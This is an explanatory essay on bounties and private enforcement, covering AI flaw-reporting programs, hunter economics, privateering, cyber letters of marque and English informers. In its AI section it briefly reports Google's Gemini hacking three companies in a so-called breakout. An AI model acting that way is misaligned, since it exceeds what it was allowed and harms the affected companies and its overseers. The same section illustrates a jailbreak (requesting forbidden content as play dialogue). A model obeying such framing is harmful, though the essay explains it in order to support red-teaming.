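# Bounties and private enforcement for finding dangerous AI behavior and misuse

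## How paying private people to find wrongdoing works

A bounty is a payment promised to whoever finds and proves a stated kind of wrongdoing or flaw. Governments and companies offer bounties for problems that their own staff cannot easily see, such as false invoices or mistakes in software. Lawyers and economists call it private enforcement when people who are not public officials detect, prove or prosecute violations, usually for a share of the money recovered.

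The United States relied on bounties and fees for many government services before it had a strong central state or a professional civil service, according to David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford Law School. It still rewards people who report fraudulent war contracts, terrorism and violations of federal environmental law. Developers of artificial intelligence now pay bounties to people who find flaws in their systems, and some proposals would reward people who expose misuse of AI or misconduct by the companies that build it.

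### A privateer, a whistleblower and a bug hunter

In July 1812, weeks after the United States went to war with Britain, the schooner *Rossie* left Baltimore with about 100 men and a letter of marque, a government license allowing a private ship to capture enemy vessels. In roughly 90 days the crew captured, sank or burned 18 British vessels worth $1.5 million, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *David and Goliath*. Such voyages cost the government nothing, because groups of private owners paid to fit out the ships. Crews earned money only if their ship made a profit, the U.S. Naval Institute (2014) notes. A prize court had to rule each capture lawful before auctioneers could sell the goods. The government then took 30 to 40 percent in tax, and the owners and crew divided what remained.

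In January 2021, MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported to the Department of Defense a score of 104 for the cybersecurity controls that its contracts required, on a scale from -203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was -142, but the company left the old figure in place. The whistleblower, its head of security Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who brings it a relator. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million, of which Berich was to receive $851,000, or 18.5 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's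 *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. A relator's share can reach 30 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025).

In April 2025 a researcher using the name Micky told Google about a flaw in its Chrome browser. A malicious website could use the flaw to escape the sandbox, the sealed-off space where a browser runs web pages, and run commands on the visitor's computer. As proof, Micky supplied a program that managed to open the computer's calculator 70 to 80 percent of the time. Google fixed the flaw in mid-May, paid Micky $250,000 and later published the details, as Kovacs reports in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*.

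### The parts of a scheme

Berich, Micky and the owners of the *Rossie* were all hunters, meaning people or firms that look for violations or flaws to earn bounties. Berich may also have had other motives. Anyone who designs a scheme for hunters has to settle five things.

| | Privateer | Whistleblower suit | Software bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a find | An enemy ship or cargo | A false claim for government money | A flaw within the program's published rules |
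| Who judges the proof | A prize court | Government lawyers, and a court if nobody settles | The company, or a platform it hires |
| Who pays | The owners of the captured property | The contractor | The company |
| Who controls the case | The captain and the ship's owners | The relator, unless the government joins the suit | The company |
| What happens afterwards | Auction of the ship and cargo | Repayment, and perhaps a change in conduct | A repair, if the company makes one |

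Control matters because it includes the power to drop a case. The *Rossie*'s crew stopped an American merchant ship and found British molasses aboard, with a forged manifest that covered half the cargo. The merchant captain said the ship belonged to a prominent politician whose friend, President Madison, would order its release, and the privateers let it go. In a qui tam suit, the relator controls the case at first, but the government takes over if it intervenes, according to the law firm Schwabe.

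The source of the money matters at least as much. Google chose to offer a reward for flaws in Chrome, whereas MORSECORP had no say in whether Berich would collect part of its settlement. A company that funds its own bounties writes the scope (the published list of what the program will and will not pay for), judges the reports and can close the program. The curl project, which maintains free software for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Oyama, Kamba and Ota recount in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026). Voluntary programs therefore work best on flaws that the company wants to hear about. A reward that the law takes from the offender can expose conduct the offender would rather hide, but it needs a statute that defines the violation, a tribunal to judge it and a defendant who can pay.

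So far AI bounties have mostly been voluntary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists programs at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also describes many AI vendors that have no clear channel for reports or accept only narrow categories of security flaw.

### What a find can be in AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. The program that writes ChatGPT's answers is one example. Most models today learn from data instead of following explicit instructions. An AI agent can carry out complex tasks with tools and little human oversight. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip might compare flights, fill in the booking forms and pay.

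Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the weakness. Before a medical chatbot is released, for example, a red-teamer might try to get it to recommend a lethal dose. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but supplies the recipe when a user asks for it as dialogue in a play, the request for dialogue is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one that works across many forbidden requests.

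Misuse is harm a person does with an AI system. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A model can behave dangerously even when no user intends harm. The cause may be a malfunction or what Bengio and colleagues call misalignment, an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters story about Google's Gemini hacking three companies, which the headline called the "first known breakout" by Google's AI.

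A bounty can achieve different things against misuse than against misbehavior by the model itself. Misuse has a human offender, who will try to hide and whom a court can fine. When the model itself misbehaves, there may be no offender, only a developer who can investigate and fix the problem. A jailbreak falls between the two, since it is a flaw in the model that matters because people can exploit it.

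### When a hunter takes part

A hunter who cares only about money takes part when the expected reward is larger than the expected cost:

p × R > c + q × L

Here p is the chance of payment, R is the reward, c is the cost of searching, q is the chance of retaliation or legal trouble, and L is the resulting loss. The left side and the search cost come from research on bug bounties. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) write the expected payoff as probability times reward and describe a net version that subtracts the search cost. The last term matters most for whistleblowers, who bear a personal cost for coming forward in Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards*.

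Suppose a hunter has a 10 percent chance of earning a $20,000 reward, so the expected reward, p × R, is $2,000. The search takes $1,200 worth of time. There is also a 2 percent chance that the company sues, which would cost the hunter $50,000, so the expected legal loss is $1,000. The total expected cost is $2,200, which is more than the expected reward, so the hunter doesn't search. The company could raise the reward above $22,000, or it could offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test its system in good faith and within stated rules. If that promise cut the chance of a suit to 0.5 percent, the expected legal loss would fall to $250 and the search would be worth making at the old reward.

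*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) includes in the search cost, c, the time a hunter spends understanding the code, writing programs and building a test setup, as well as the income given up elsewhere. The paper allows c to be negative for people who enjoy the search. The legal loss, L, can come from criminal charges or a civil suit, and The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* describes a researcher who went public about a company's attempts to intimidate him. For an employee, L may include the loss of a career. Professor Iwasaki, speaking to Whistleblower Network News, lists dismissal and informal blacklisting among the dangers, and argues that rewards should reflect them because laws against retaliation do not fully prevent it.

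The chance of payment also falls as other hunters join, because only the first valid report of a bug earns the bounty. It falls as a program ages, too. Across 35 public programs, Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of discovery declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. When a program reaches ten times its earlier age, it yields new finds at about 40 percent of the earlier rate.

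The formula leaves out hunters' motives other than money. Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate by Sridhar and Ng, based on more than 3,800 months of program data, that the number of reports responds only weakly to the size of the bounty. Doubling R is therefore unlikely to double the number of finds. Reputation and curiosity may explain much of this weak response.

### What one real find costs

The sponsor faces a different sum. Someone has to do the triage, which means sorting incoming reports into real, false, duplicate and out of scope, and that work costs money whether or not a report is any good. The cost of one real find is:

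h / v + r

In this formula, h is the cost of reviewing one report, v is the confirmed rate (the share of submitted reports that prove valid), and r is the reward. The formula follows from the model in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016), in which an organization pays to process every report but pays a bounty only on valid ones. Dividing the total cost by the number of valid reports gives the cost per valid report.

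Suppose a company pays $100 to review each report and a $1,000 reward for each real one, and one report in four is real. The company reviews four reports for each real one, so each real report costs $400 in reviews plus the $1,000 reward, or $1,400. If only one report in fifty is real and the reward stays the same, reviews cost $5,000 per real report and the total rises to $6,000.

We should expect a low confirmed rate when hunters lose nothing by filing a bad report. Laszka and colleagues prove that in their model, without a rule against invalid reports, a hunter's best choice is to spend no time on checking, because checking takes effort and the organization will do it anyway. Their figures from real platforms fit this. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, classed 54 percent of submissions as invalid before it tightened its rules in 2015, and about 25 percent afterwards.

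Such rules raise the hunter's c in order to raise the sponsor's v. Oyama and colleagues modeled this trade-off for rules such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations. In their base case, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to about 9. Attackers never submit reports, so they keep searching as before and reach more of the flaws first. If triage were free, the company's total cost would rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. With a modest triage burden it barely rises, from 14.95 to 15.01, and with a heavy enough burden the rules reduce it. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from measurements, and apply to a company that leaves its bounty unchanged. In the same calibration, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rules.

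### Four tests of a scheme

A bounty achieves very little if the wrongdoing was about to come out anyway. The case for paying is strongest when only insiders know the facts. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, relies on doctors and hospitals to report accurately what treatment they gave, which is why an employee willing to talk is so valuable, according to Marginal Revolution. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had revealed a set of corporate frauds. Employees revealed 19 percent, auditors 14 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets, 6 percent.

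A bounty's total cost to society includes the time of hunters who find nothing, which the sponsor's bill leaves out. If ten people each spend $1,200 of time and one of them succeeds, society has used up $12,000 of skilled work. The reward doesn't add to this total, because it only moves money from the sponsor to the winner. Duplicate reports also waste effort, as *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) points out.

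*Is the problem then corrected?* Google repaired Chrome within about a month, and the fix also went out to Edge, Opera, Vivaldi and Brave, according to *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025). MORSECORP corrected its false score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, so Berich's suit plausibly helped. But by the dates in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement, the gaps in the company's security controls had ended in February, before the subpoena arrived. The suit recovered money for the government, but it is harder to tell whether it made the company's network safer.

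Rewards can create perverse incentives, leading people to do harm or waste others' effort in order to collect them. An insider whose reward grows with the size of a fraud, for example, has a reason to let it continue. False accusations are a more familiar worry, but the evidence on them is fairly reassuring so far. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo likewise report that fraudulent claims have not been a major problem in several US programs, though they want tougher penalties for false reports wherever severe retaliation calls for larger rewards. Standards of proof can also cause harm. Oyama and colleagues write that the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to bounty programs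 and earned nothing, because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have required an actual attack.

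## Privateers and licensed capture at sea until 1856

Sovereigns began granting letters of marque in the twelfth century to regulate private revenge. A merchant who had lost goods to a foreigner at sea could get a license to recover the loss from that foreigner's countrymen. By 1812 governments used the letters to wage war, and a shipowner could apply for one without having a grievance. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant these letters alongside the power to declare war.

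Privateers could put to sea within weeks of a declaration of war. When Congress declared war on Britain on June 18, 1812, the US Navy had eight seaworthy ships. Eleven days later, some Baltimore investors who had expected the war already held a commission, the American term for the license, for their ship *Comet*. It left harbor on July 12 and took its first prize, the 400-ton *Henry*, two weeks later (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015, *Privateers! Their History and Future*). In the American Revolution, about 700 licensed privateers had fought alongside a navy of about 100 ships.

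### From the license to the auction

Before a privateer sailed, its owners had to post a bond, which they would forfeit if the ship broke the rules. Congress set the bond at $5,000 for a crew of fewer than 150 men and $10,000 for a larger one. Each bond needed at least two sureties, people who promised to pay if the owners did not. The sureties could have no financial stake in the voyage, so they could lose money through the captain's misconduct but not profit from it.

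Fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000, not counting advances on wages. The investors usually kept half the shares in the ship's earnings, and the captain and crew divided the other half. Merchant ships that turned to raiding also paid their crews fixed wages, unlike ships built for raiding alone. The first sailor to spot a prize received bonus shares, as did the first to board one that fought back. Injured men received insurance payments, and a dead man's shares went to his heirs.

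After a capture, the captain put a small crew aboard the prize to sail it to the nearest friendly port. Nobody could lawfully disturb the cargo until the prize court had ruled. The judges read the ship's papers and questioned the captured officers, crew and passengers to determine whether the vessel belonged to the enemy. If they found that the privateer had acted without just cause, they could make its owners compensate the victims.

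The license also protected the crew. Courts throughout the world recognized it, and a British warship that caught an American privateer had to treat the men like captured US Navy sailors. Pirates, by contrast, faced punishment as criminals. The United States set up prize courts abroad, including one in Paris where Benjamin Franklin was a judge.

### What the *Hopewell* paid a sailor

Tabarrok's *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers* (2007) opens with the British ship *Hopewell*, which left the Dutch colony of Surinam in August 1812 with sugar, molasses, cotton, coffee and cocoa. Her captain expected the cargo to fetch £40,000 in London. She carried 14 guns and 25 men, and sailed with five other vessels for protection, but lost sight of them on August 13. Two days later an armed schooner, the *Comet*, approached fast.

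Captain Thomas Boyle and his crew held 256.75 shares, and Boyle had another 13.25 to give as rewards. An able seaman with two shares received $210.78, according to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, so each share was worth $105.39.

| Rank | Shares | Payment for the *Hopewell* |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 | $1,686.24 |
| First lieutenant | 9 | $948.51 |
| Captain of marines | 6 | $632.34 |
| Able seaman | 2 | $210.78 |
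| Greenhand (a novice) | 1 | $105.39 |

The 270 shares total about $28,500. If the owners received the other half, the ship and cargo brought in about $57,000 after charges. Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took half of a prize's value, so the sale price would have been near $114,000.

The seaman's payment equaled about seven months' wages in other work. Over the whole war, the *Comet*'s owners received an estimated $220,000, almost nine times the cost of fitting out a typical privateer. But the *Comet* was unusually successful, and many crews came home with nothing. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010) compiled data on 2,483 British cruises for *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*. They conclude that between 1688 and 1815 privateering was a popular and potentially flourishing business that did real damage to enemy trade.

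### What the reward left out

Privateers went after ships they could sell. An enemy warship was dangerous to attack and carried little cargo, so a crew working for shares had good reason to avoid it, even if its loss would have helped the war effort. The British government tried to correct this by paying bounties for captured enemy warships. Some merchants also paid a ship to patrol the waters near their port. But such payments were rare, and most privateers' only income came from their captures.

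The same incentive affected prisoners. The law required privateers to feed and guard their prisoners, which was expensive and cut voyages short. When a captain took a vessel too cheap to be worth sending home, he could load it with prisoners and release them on parole, which restricted what they could do afterwards. This suited the privateer and the prisoners, but the government that issued the license benefited less because the enemy kept its supply of sailors.

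Pay by the share probably also drew recruits away from the navy. Naval sailors had weaker financial incentives, and recruiting officers had to compete with stories like the *Hopewell*'s.

European governments disagreed about whether a privateer could take enemy goods from a neutral ship, and traders had good reason to disguise who owned a cargo. A suspicious captain might find forged papers, as the *Rossie*'s crew did aboard an American merchant ship, or he might ruin an honest merchant's voyage, though a court could order compensation months later. Some captains, including Captain Kidd, turned to piracy out of self-interest, crossing what American Heritage calls a "very fine line." A nineteenth-century American writer on maritime law, quoted by the naval blog CDR Salamander, called privateering "liable to gross abuses."

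### The economists' case for privateering

Economists have generally judged privateers more favorably than lawyers and admirals have. *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power* (Anderson and Gifford, 1991) begins with Ronald Coase's finding that private enterprise can provide a lighthouse service. Lighthouses were a textbook example of something only a government could supply, because no ship can be charged for seeing the light. Sea power seems even harder to supply privately.

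Tabarrok's 2007 paper, *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, argues more narrowly that privateering was a form of contracting out, within incentives and constraints that the government established. That seems right. Investors supplied the ships and men, but the *Comet*'s investors could not have lawfully sold the *Hopewell* without a public license and a public court.

In *Was privateering plunder efficient?* (2011), Leeson and Nowrasteh argue that raiding destroys less wealth when raiders and their victims trade with each other, and that both can gain if enemies can enforce contracts and bargaining is easy. Their main example is ransom. Instead of sending a captured ship to port, a privateer could sell it back to its captain for a promise of later payment. The captain received papers that protected the ship if another American privateer stopped it. Boyle ransomed ships this way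 at least four times during the War of 1812, for $5,000 each time.

Suppose a privateer captures a ship that, with its cargo, is worth $20,000 to its owners. He is short of men and far from a friendly port. After charges, and allowing for the risk of losing the prize on the way, he expects to make $6,000 by sending it to port. Any ransom between $6,000 and $20,000 then leaves both sides better off. At $10,000, the privateer makes $4,000 more than he expected from sending the ship in, the owners keep property worth $10,000 more than they paid, and the ship is neither burned nor fought over again.

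The difficulty was getting an enemy to keep his promise once he had sailed away. Privateers had three ways to enforce it:

- The captured captain personally guaranteed the ransom. An American could not sue the British shipowner in a British court, but he could sue the captain, who could in turn sue the owner there.
- If the owner's other ships entered an American or foreign port, the privateer's agents could go to court to seize them.
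- The privateer often kept a hostage, usually the captain or another officer, until the money arrived.

In 1782 Parliament made ransom promises unenforceable in British courts, but British merchants kept paying ransoms because courts in other countries still upheld the contracts.

If privateering was meant to move wealth from British merchants to American investors, ransom was the less wasteful way to do it. But a government at war also wanted to deprive its enemy of ships and sailors, and a ransomed ship returned to service. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh acknowledge this drawback but point out that ransom also let a privateer stay at sea longer and hunt closer to the enemy's coast.

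### Bonds, courts and lawful conduct

The bond looks like the main safeguard against misconduct, but it was small compared with what a good prize could bring. Suppose the owners of a privateer are tempted to keep an innocent ship that would earn them $28,000, roughly the owners' half of the *Hopewell*. Let *d* be the chance that a court discovers the truth and *L* the loss if it does. The unlawful capture pays whenever

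(1 − d) × $28,000 > d × L

If the owners risk only a $10,000 bond, they come out ahead unless *d* is above 74 percent. A court could also sell the privateer itself to satisfy a judgment, and adding a $25,000 ship to the possible loss lowers the threshold to 44 percent.

The prize court did more than the bond to keep conduct lawful because it raised *d*. It examined each prize before the sale and heard from the people who had been aboard, who had good reason to speak up. It also controlled the payment. A crew working for shares earned nothing from a ship that the judges released, so a doubtful capture wasted their time and tied up men they needed for the next capture. The payment helped keep conduct lawful only because it came after the ruling.

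American judges did rule against American captors. They threw out the first two American captures of the war because the British skippers had not had a chance to learn it had begun. But the court could do little about a ship that never reached it. A crew that burned a vessel at sea or sold its cargo in secret left no papers for a judge to read, and we cannot learn from court records how often that happened. The bond mattered most in these cases, because victims who got home could still complain.

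### The Declaration of Paris

In 1856, after the Crimean War, the leading European naval powers agreed in the Declaration of Paris that privateering "is, and remains, abolished." They also agreed on rules for neutral trade, which had long been disputed. They would no longer seize enemy goods on neutral ships or neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband such as weapons. Neutrals would have to respect a blockade only if ships actually enforced it.

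By then privateering was already in decline. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh attribute this partly to governments becoming better at collecting taxes. Governments could then afford permanent navies, so free ships attracted them less. They also note that a few extra cannon and men could turn an eighteenth-century merchant ship into a raider, but later warships had no civilian equivalent. The abstract of Tabarrok's earlier paper instead blames the federal government for making privateers' performance hard to monitor. For Britain, Hillmann and Gathmann stress that overseas trade expanded while revenue from raiding fell. Their explanation fits the hunter's calculation in the previous section, because a merchant who can earn more from trade gives up more by going raiding.

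The United States refused to sign. Secretary of State William Marcy argued that a country that gave up privateers would need large permanent forces, which were expensive, threatened liberty and tempted governments into war. Crawford explains that Washington would renounce privateering only if the agreement also ended all capture of private property at sea. Otherwise a country with a large navy could still seize the merchant ships of countries that had given up their means of retaliating.

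The United States has nevertheless complied with the ban in its wars since then, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque*. Congress implicitly accepted the ban in 1961 by approving the UN Convention on the High Seas. The Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque.

### Letters of marque for hackers

Some members of Congress now want to use that power against online crime. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 4988, which would let the executive branch license private operators to pursue foreign cybercriminals (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act*, 2025). The National (2026) reported that one commentator compared the bill to a bug bounty program. The comparison is loose, because bug hunters test the systems of companies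 that have invited reports, while these operators would break into computers without the owners' consent.

Senator Mike Lee introduced a more detailed bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. License holders could use malware to disrupt foreign groups the president had named as threats, and could seize those groups' assets, including cryptocurrency. The president could claim up to 15 percent of recovered assets for the government to fund further bounties. Someone without a license could earn up to 5 percent for information that led to a recovery. Lee described the scheme as "splitting the profits with the federal government" in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

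Neither approach has come close to becoming law. Lee's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to *S. 5000 (119th)* (2026) from the bill tracker Policy Soup. By September it was "going nowhere," as Hardy put it in *Missed the Marque* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

The Trump administration has taken a different approach in *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12. It sets up a program in which vetted American companies, under government control, spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups. News coverage called these companies privateers. Hardy objects that the memorandum relies on law enforcement powers and never mentions letters of marque or prizes.

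| | Privateers in 1812 | Lee's bill | White House memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Enemy ships and cargo | Foreign people and groups on a public registry | Foreign criminal groups that no government runs |
| Approval | A license | A license | A license-like contract, plus written approval of each operation |
| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000 | Whatever the president considers sufficient | At least $1 million, if the department requires one |
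| Payment | Shares in the prize | Recovered assets and bounties | Unsettled |
| Review of a seizure | Prize court | No provision | Officials in advance, and a court where other law demands it |

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that, in mid-October, officials were preparing to appoint the program's leaders but still had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them. Hardy doubts that the program will attract the talent it needs, because participants would face considerable legal risk for no apparent financial reward. Lee's bill does offer rewards, but they come mostly from seized assets, which would draw hunters toward criminals with large cryptocurrency holdings. Hunters would have little reason to pursue a group that shuts down hospitals but keeps its money out of reach, just as privateers in 1812 had little reason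 to attack warships, unless the president used the bill's power to offer a separate bounty.

The risk of misattributing an attack is a serious objection to both plans. A privateer could usually read a ship's flag and papers, whereas hackers route attacks through other people's computers. The memorandum excludes groups that a foreign government wholly directs, but CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that criminals and states have become hard to separate, especially in Russia. Telling them apart could take months of intelligence work, and the chance to act may pass in that time. The memorandum therefore presumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This speeds up approval but makes it more likely that a company will attack a foreign state by accident. A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved operation, for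 instance by hitting an American system, must stop and notify the government.

Companies have also told officials they worry that criminals, particularly drug cartels, might retaliate against their staff, according to CSIS, which wants the government to prepare plans for protecting employees. Governments may also be held liable. Britain had to pay the United States for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a Confederate raider built in a British shipyard, and the Center for Maritime Strategy asks whether American taxpayers want to be similarly liable for the acts of a few adventurers.

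The least excusable flaw in Lee's bill is that it has no prize court, because the old system depended so heavily on one. The bill requires a bond and a five-year log of operations, but it doesn't require a judge to decide whether seized money belonged to the criminal. It also bars lawsuits against license holders over acts that their letters expressly authorize. A seized wallet may hold the savings of fraud victims, and unlike a captured ship, it has no crew to question about ownership. One of the bill's stated purposes is to return stolen funds to American victims, but it creates no procedure for them to claim the money. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot program for seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That pilot would be a sensible place to test a modern prize court, with the hunter's share withheld until the owners have had a chance to object.

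## Paid informers and the first qui tam suits, to 1943

Informers, unlike privateers, made money from their own neighbors. In 695 King Wihtred of Kent declared that whoever informed on a man working on the Sabbath would receive half the fine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*. Such statutes were common in English law by the sixteenth century.

Lawyers called a person who sued under one of these laws a common informer. He did not have to show that the offense had harmed him. Some statutes gave him the whole penalty. If part of it went to the king, the poor or some public use, the case was a qui tam suit, as Beck (2022) explains in *Popular Enforcement of Controversial Legislation*.

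England relied on informers because it had no police force and no professional prosecutors. A victim or a third party had to bring most offenders to court (Gerwin, Opgen-Rhein and Ziegler, 2024, *The Vigilant Subject and the Dynamics and Discourses of Authority*). Informers also watched the few officials there were. In 1591 the warden of London's Fleet prison complained about an informer who was suing him for charging excessive fees. Beck (2018) found that American colonies, states and early Congresses also let informers collect penalties from officials who broke the law.

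The government paid informers only if they won, but it gave up control of their cases, since an informer's decision to prosecute or settle bound even the Crown. Sir Edward Coke, the leading jurist of the early seventeenth century, called informers "viperous vermin" but wanted to regulate them rather than get rid of them.

The abuses that worried Coke and later critics fall into four kinds:

- Manufacturing offenses means causing or inventing a violation in order to collect the reward for it.
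- Extortion means using the threat of a lawsuit to obtain a private payment.
- Collusion means arranging a weak or sham case with the offender to protect him from a real one.
- Claiming what is already known means collecting a reward for facts that officials already had, or would soon have had without help.

### Extortion and collusion under the English statutes

Informers in Coke's day could file every case at Westminster, wherever the offense had allegedly happened. A defendant from a distant county had to travel to London and wait there for trial. Many defendants, guilty or not, found it cheaper to pay the informer to drop the case. From 1587, Parliament let some defendants make their first appearance through an attorney, and in 1589 it required informers to sue in the county where the offense took place.

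Informers still had other ways to pressure defendants. In the nineteenth century, the sheriffs of London described how informers enforcing a law against illegal insurance had a defendant arrested on a Saturday evening and claimed several penalties at once, so that he could not get bail without the informers' consent. He was likely to pay to avoid spending Sunday in custody. Businesses in London and other cities also paid informers regular hush money.

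A guilty defendant could also gain from a secret settlement. Suppose the penalty is £100, the informer's share is half, and both sides expect a conviction. In court, the informer would make £50 and the defendant would lose £100, so any private payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The Crown gets nothing from such a settlement, and the defendant may carry on breaking the law. Parliament tried to prevent these settlements by punishing informers who made them without a court's permission.

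Some offenders used collusion to exploit the rule that nobody could be made to pay twice for the same offense. An offender asked a friend to sue him before anyone else did. The friend then signed a release, or won a judgment and presumably didn't collect most of the money. When a real informer sued, the offender showed the court the release or judgment. Parliament responded by barring private releases in these cases and denying effect to collusive judgments.

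It is hard to tell how much of informers' work was abusive. A successful secret settlement left no court record, and most surviving descriptions of informers come from people who despised them. Gerwin and colleagues warn that historians have often repeated these hostile accounts without testing them. They also reject the usual view that reforms had nearly ended informing by the 1620s, since Parliament kept passing new statutes that relied on it, and it spread as never before between 1680 and 1710.

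Honest informers also suffered for informing. In 1767 Thomas Bright, a Wiltshire laborer who had been involved in poaching himself, informed on the seller and the buyer of the game. His neighbors threatened to knock him on the head. The parish official responsible for poor relief refused to help him, although Bright said he had no bread in the house.

### Gin informers and thief-takers

The Gin Act of 1736 required anyone selling spirits in small quantities to buy a license for £50 a year. Most shops could not afford one, and thousands kept selling without a license. The penalty was £100, and the informer received half. Street hawkers were fined £10, and those who could not pay faced two months of hard labor.

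Shopkeepers protected themselves by serving only customers they trusted, so informers had to trick them into a sale. Beck describes informers who appealed to a seller's sympathy to get a drink and then reported the sale. Others lied in court about people who had sold nothing, or took money to keep quiet. Crowds attacked informers and killed several of them. The courts gave up enforcing the law, and Parliament eventually replaced it. The rewards produced many cases, but they also increased public opposition to a law that many people already disliked.

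The reward for catching a robber was far larger. From 1692 the government paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and it later offered the same for convicting burglars and some other offenders. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752 it added £100 if the robbery took place in or near London. The combined £140 was three and a half times what an artisan's family spent in a year, according to figures in Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*. Judges usually divided the reward among several people.

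Thief-takers were private individuals who caught thieves for these rewards or recovered stolen goods for a fee. The best known, Jonathan Wild, was responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. He could control thieves by threatening to turn them in, and he staged crimes. The authorities executed him in 1725.

Stephen McDaniel's gang organized more elaborate crimes. In 1754 a member named Blee persuaded two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to join him in a highway robbery. Another member played the victim, and a third bought the stolen goods. McDaniel arrested Kelly and Ellis, while Blee escaped. The gang had chosen a place where residents added £20 to the official reward. A jury convicted the two men, but a constable, Joseph Cox, caught Blee and exposed the plot.

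Joshua Kidden, a porter, had already been hanged in February 1754 because of the same gang. Blee offered him work moving goods at night, then suggested on the way home that they rob a woman they met. Kidden refused. McDaniel arrested him anyway, and the woman, who was working with the gang, accused him of robbing her. A jury later convicted McDaniel and two accomplices of murdering Kidden through perjury, but they escaped execution. The history website London Lives suggests that officials either doubted whether perjury could legally amount to murder or feared what the gang might reveal about them.

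A contemporary account put the gang's earnings from trials at London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, at £1,720, equal to 43 rewards of £40. Such a gang had an advantage over an honest thief-taker because it knew in advance when the crime would happen, who would commit it and what the witnesses would say. A court that relied on that testimony had little chance of noticing the fraud.

Historians disagree about how typical the gang was. Ruth Paley, who studied London's thief-takers in these years, believes such corruption was endemic, but Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence of widespread corruption beyond the famous scandals. They identified 485 people who received shares of rewards between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5 percent appeared in the records of only one court session. Most were victims or witnesses who happened to be involved.

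Clayton and Shoemaker also show that the reward changed behavior. Courts tried over two-thirds more defendants for highway robbery when the £100 reward was available than in comparable periods when it had lapsed. Part of the difference may reflect an increase in robberies, since the government offered the reward when robbery seemed to be rising. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8 percent of accused highway robbers guilty of the full offense, against 32.6 percent for all offenses. A conviction on a lesser charge earned no reward, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate.

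The full charge carried the death penalty. A defendant in Surrey called the rewards "blood money" in 1751, and the phrase became more common in London as executions increased in the 1780s. Parliament ended the automatic payments in 1818. In 1749, the magistrate Henry Fielding had started paying a retainer to a small group of men based at his Bow Street office to catch criminals, but they still collected rewards. One of their successors, John Townshend, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers were "dangerous creatures" because profit could bias their evidence toward conviction.

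Common informers lasted much longer. In the twentieth century, some made a living by suing under a 1780 Sunday observance law, and their suits shut down charity events for British troops. Parliament abolished what remained of the system in 1951.

### Customs officers, Sanborn and the turn to salaries

The United States paid its own officials in much the same way. From 1789, customs officers received part of the penalties they imposed on importers, a share called a moiety, meaning a half. During and after the Civil War, Congress raised tariffs and gave officers more power to search merchants' books, which made moieties much more valuable.

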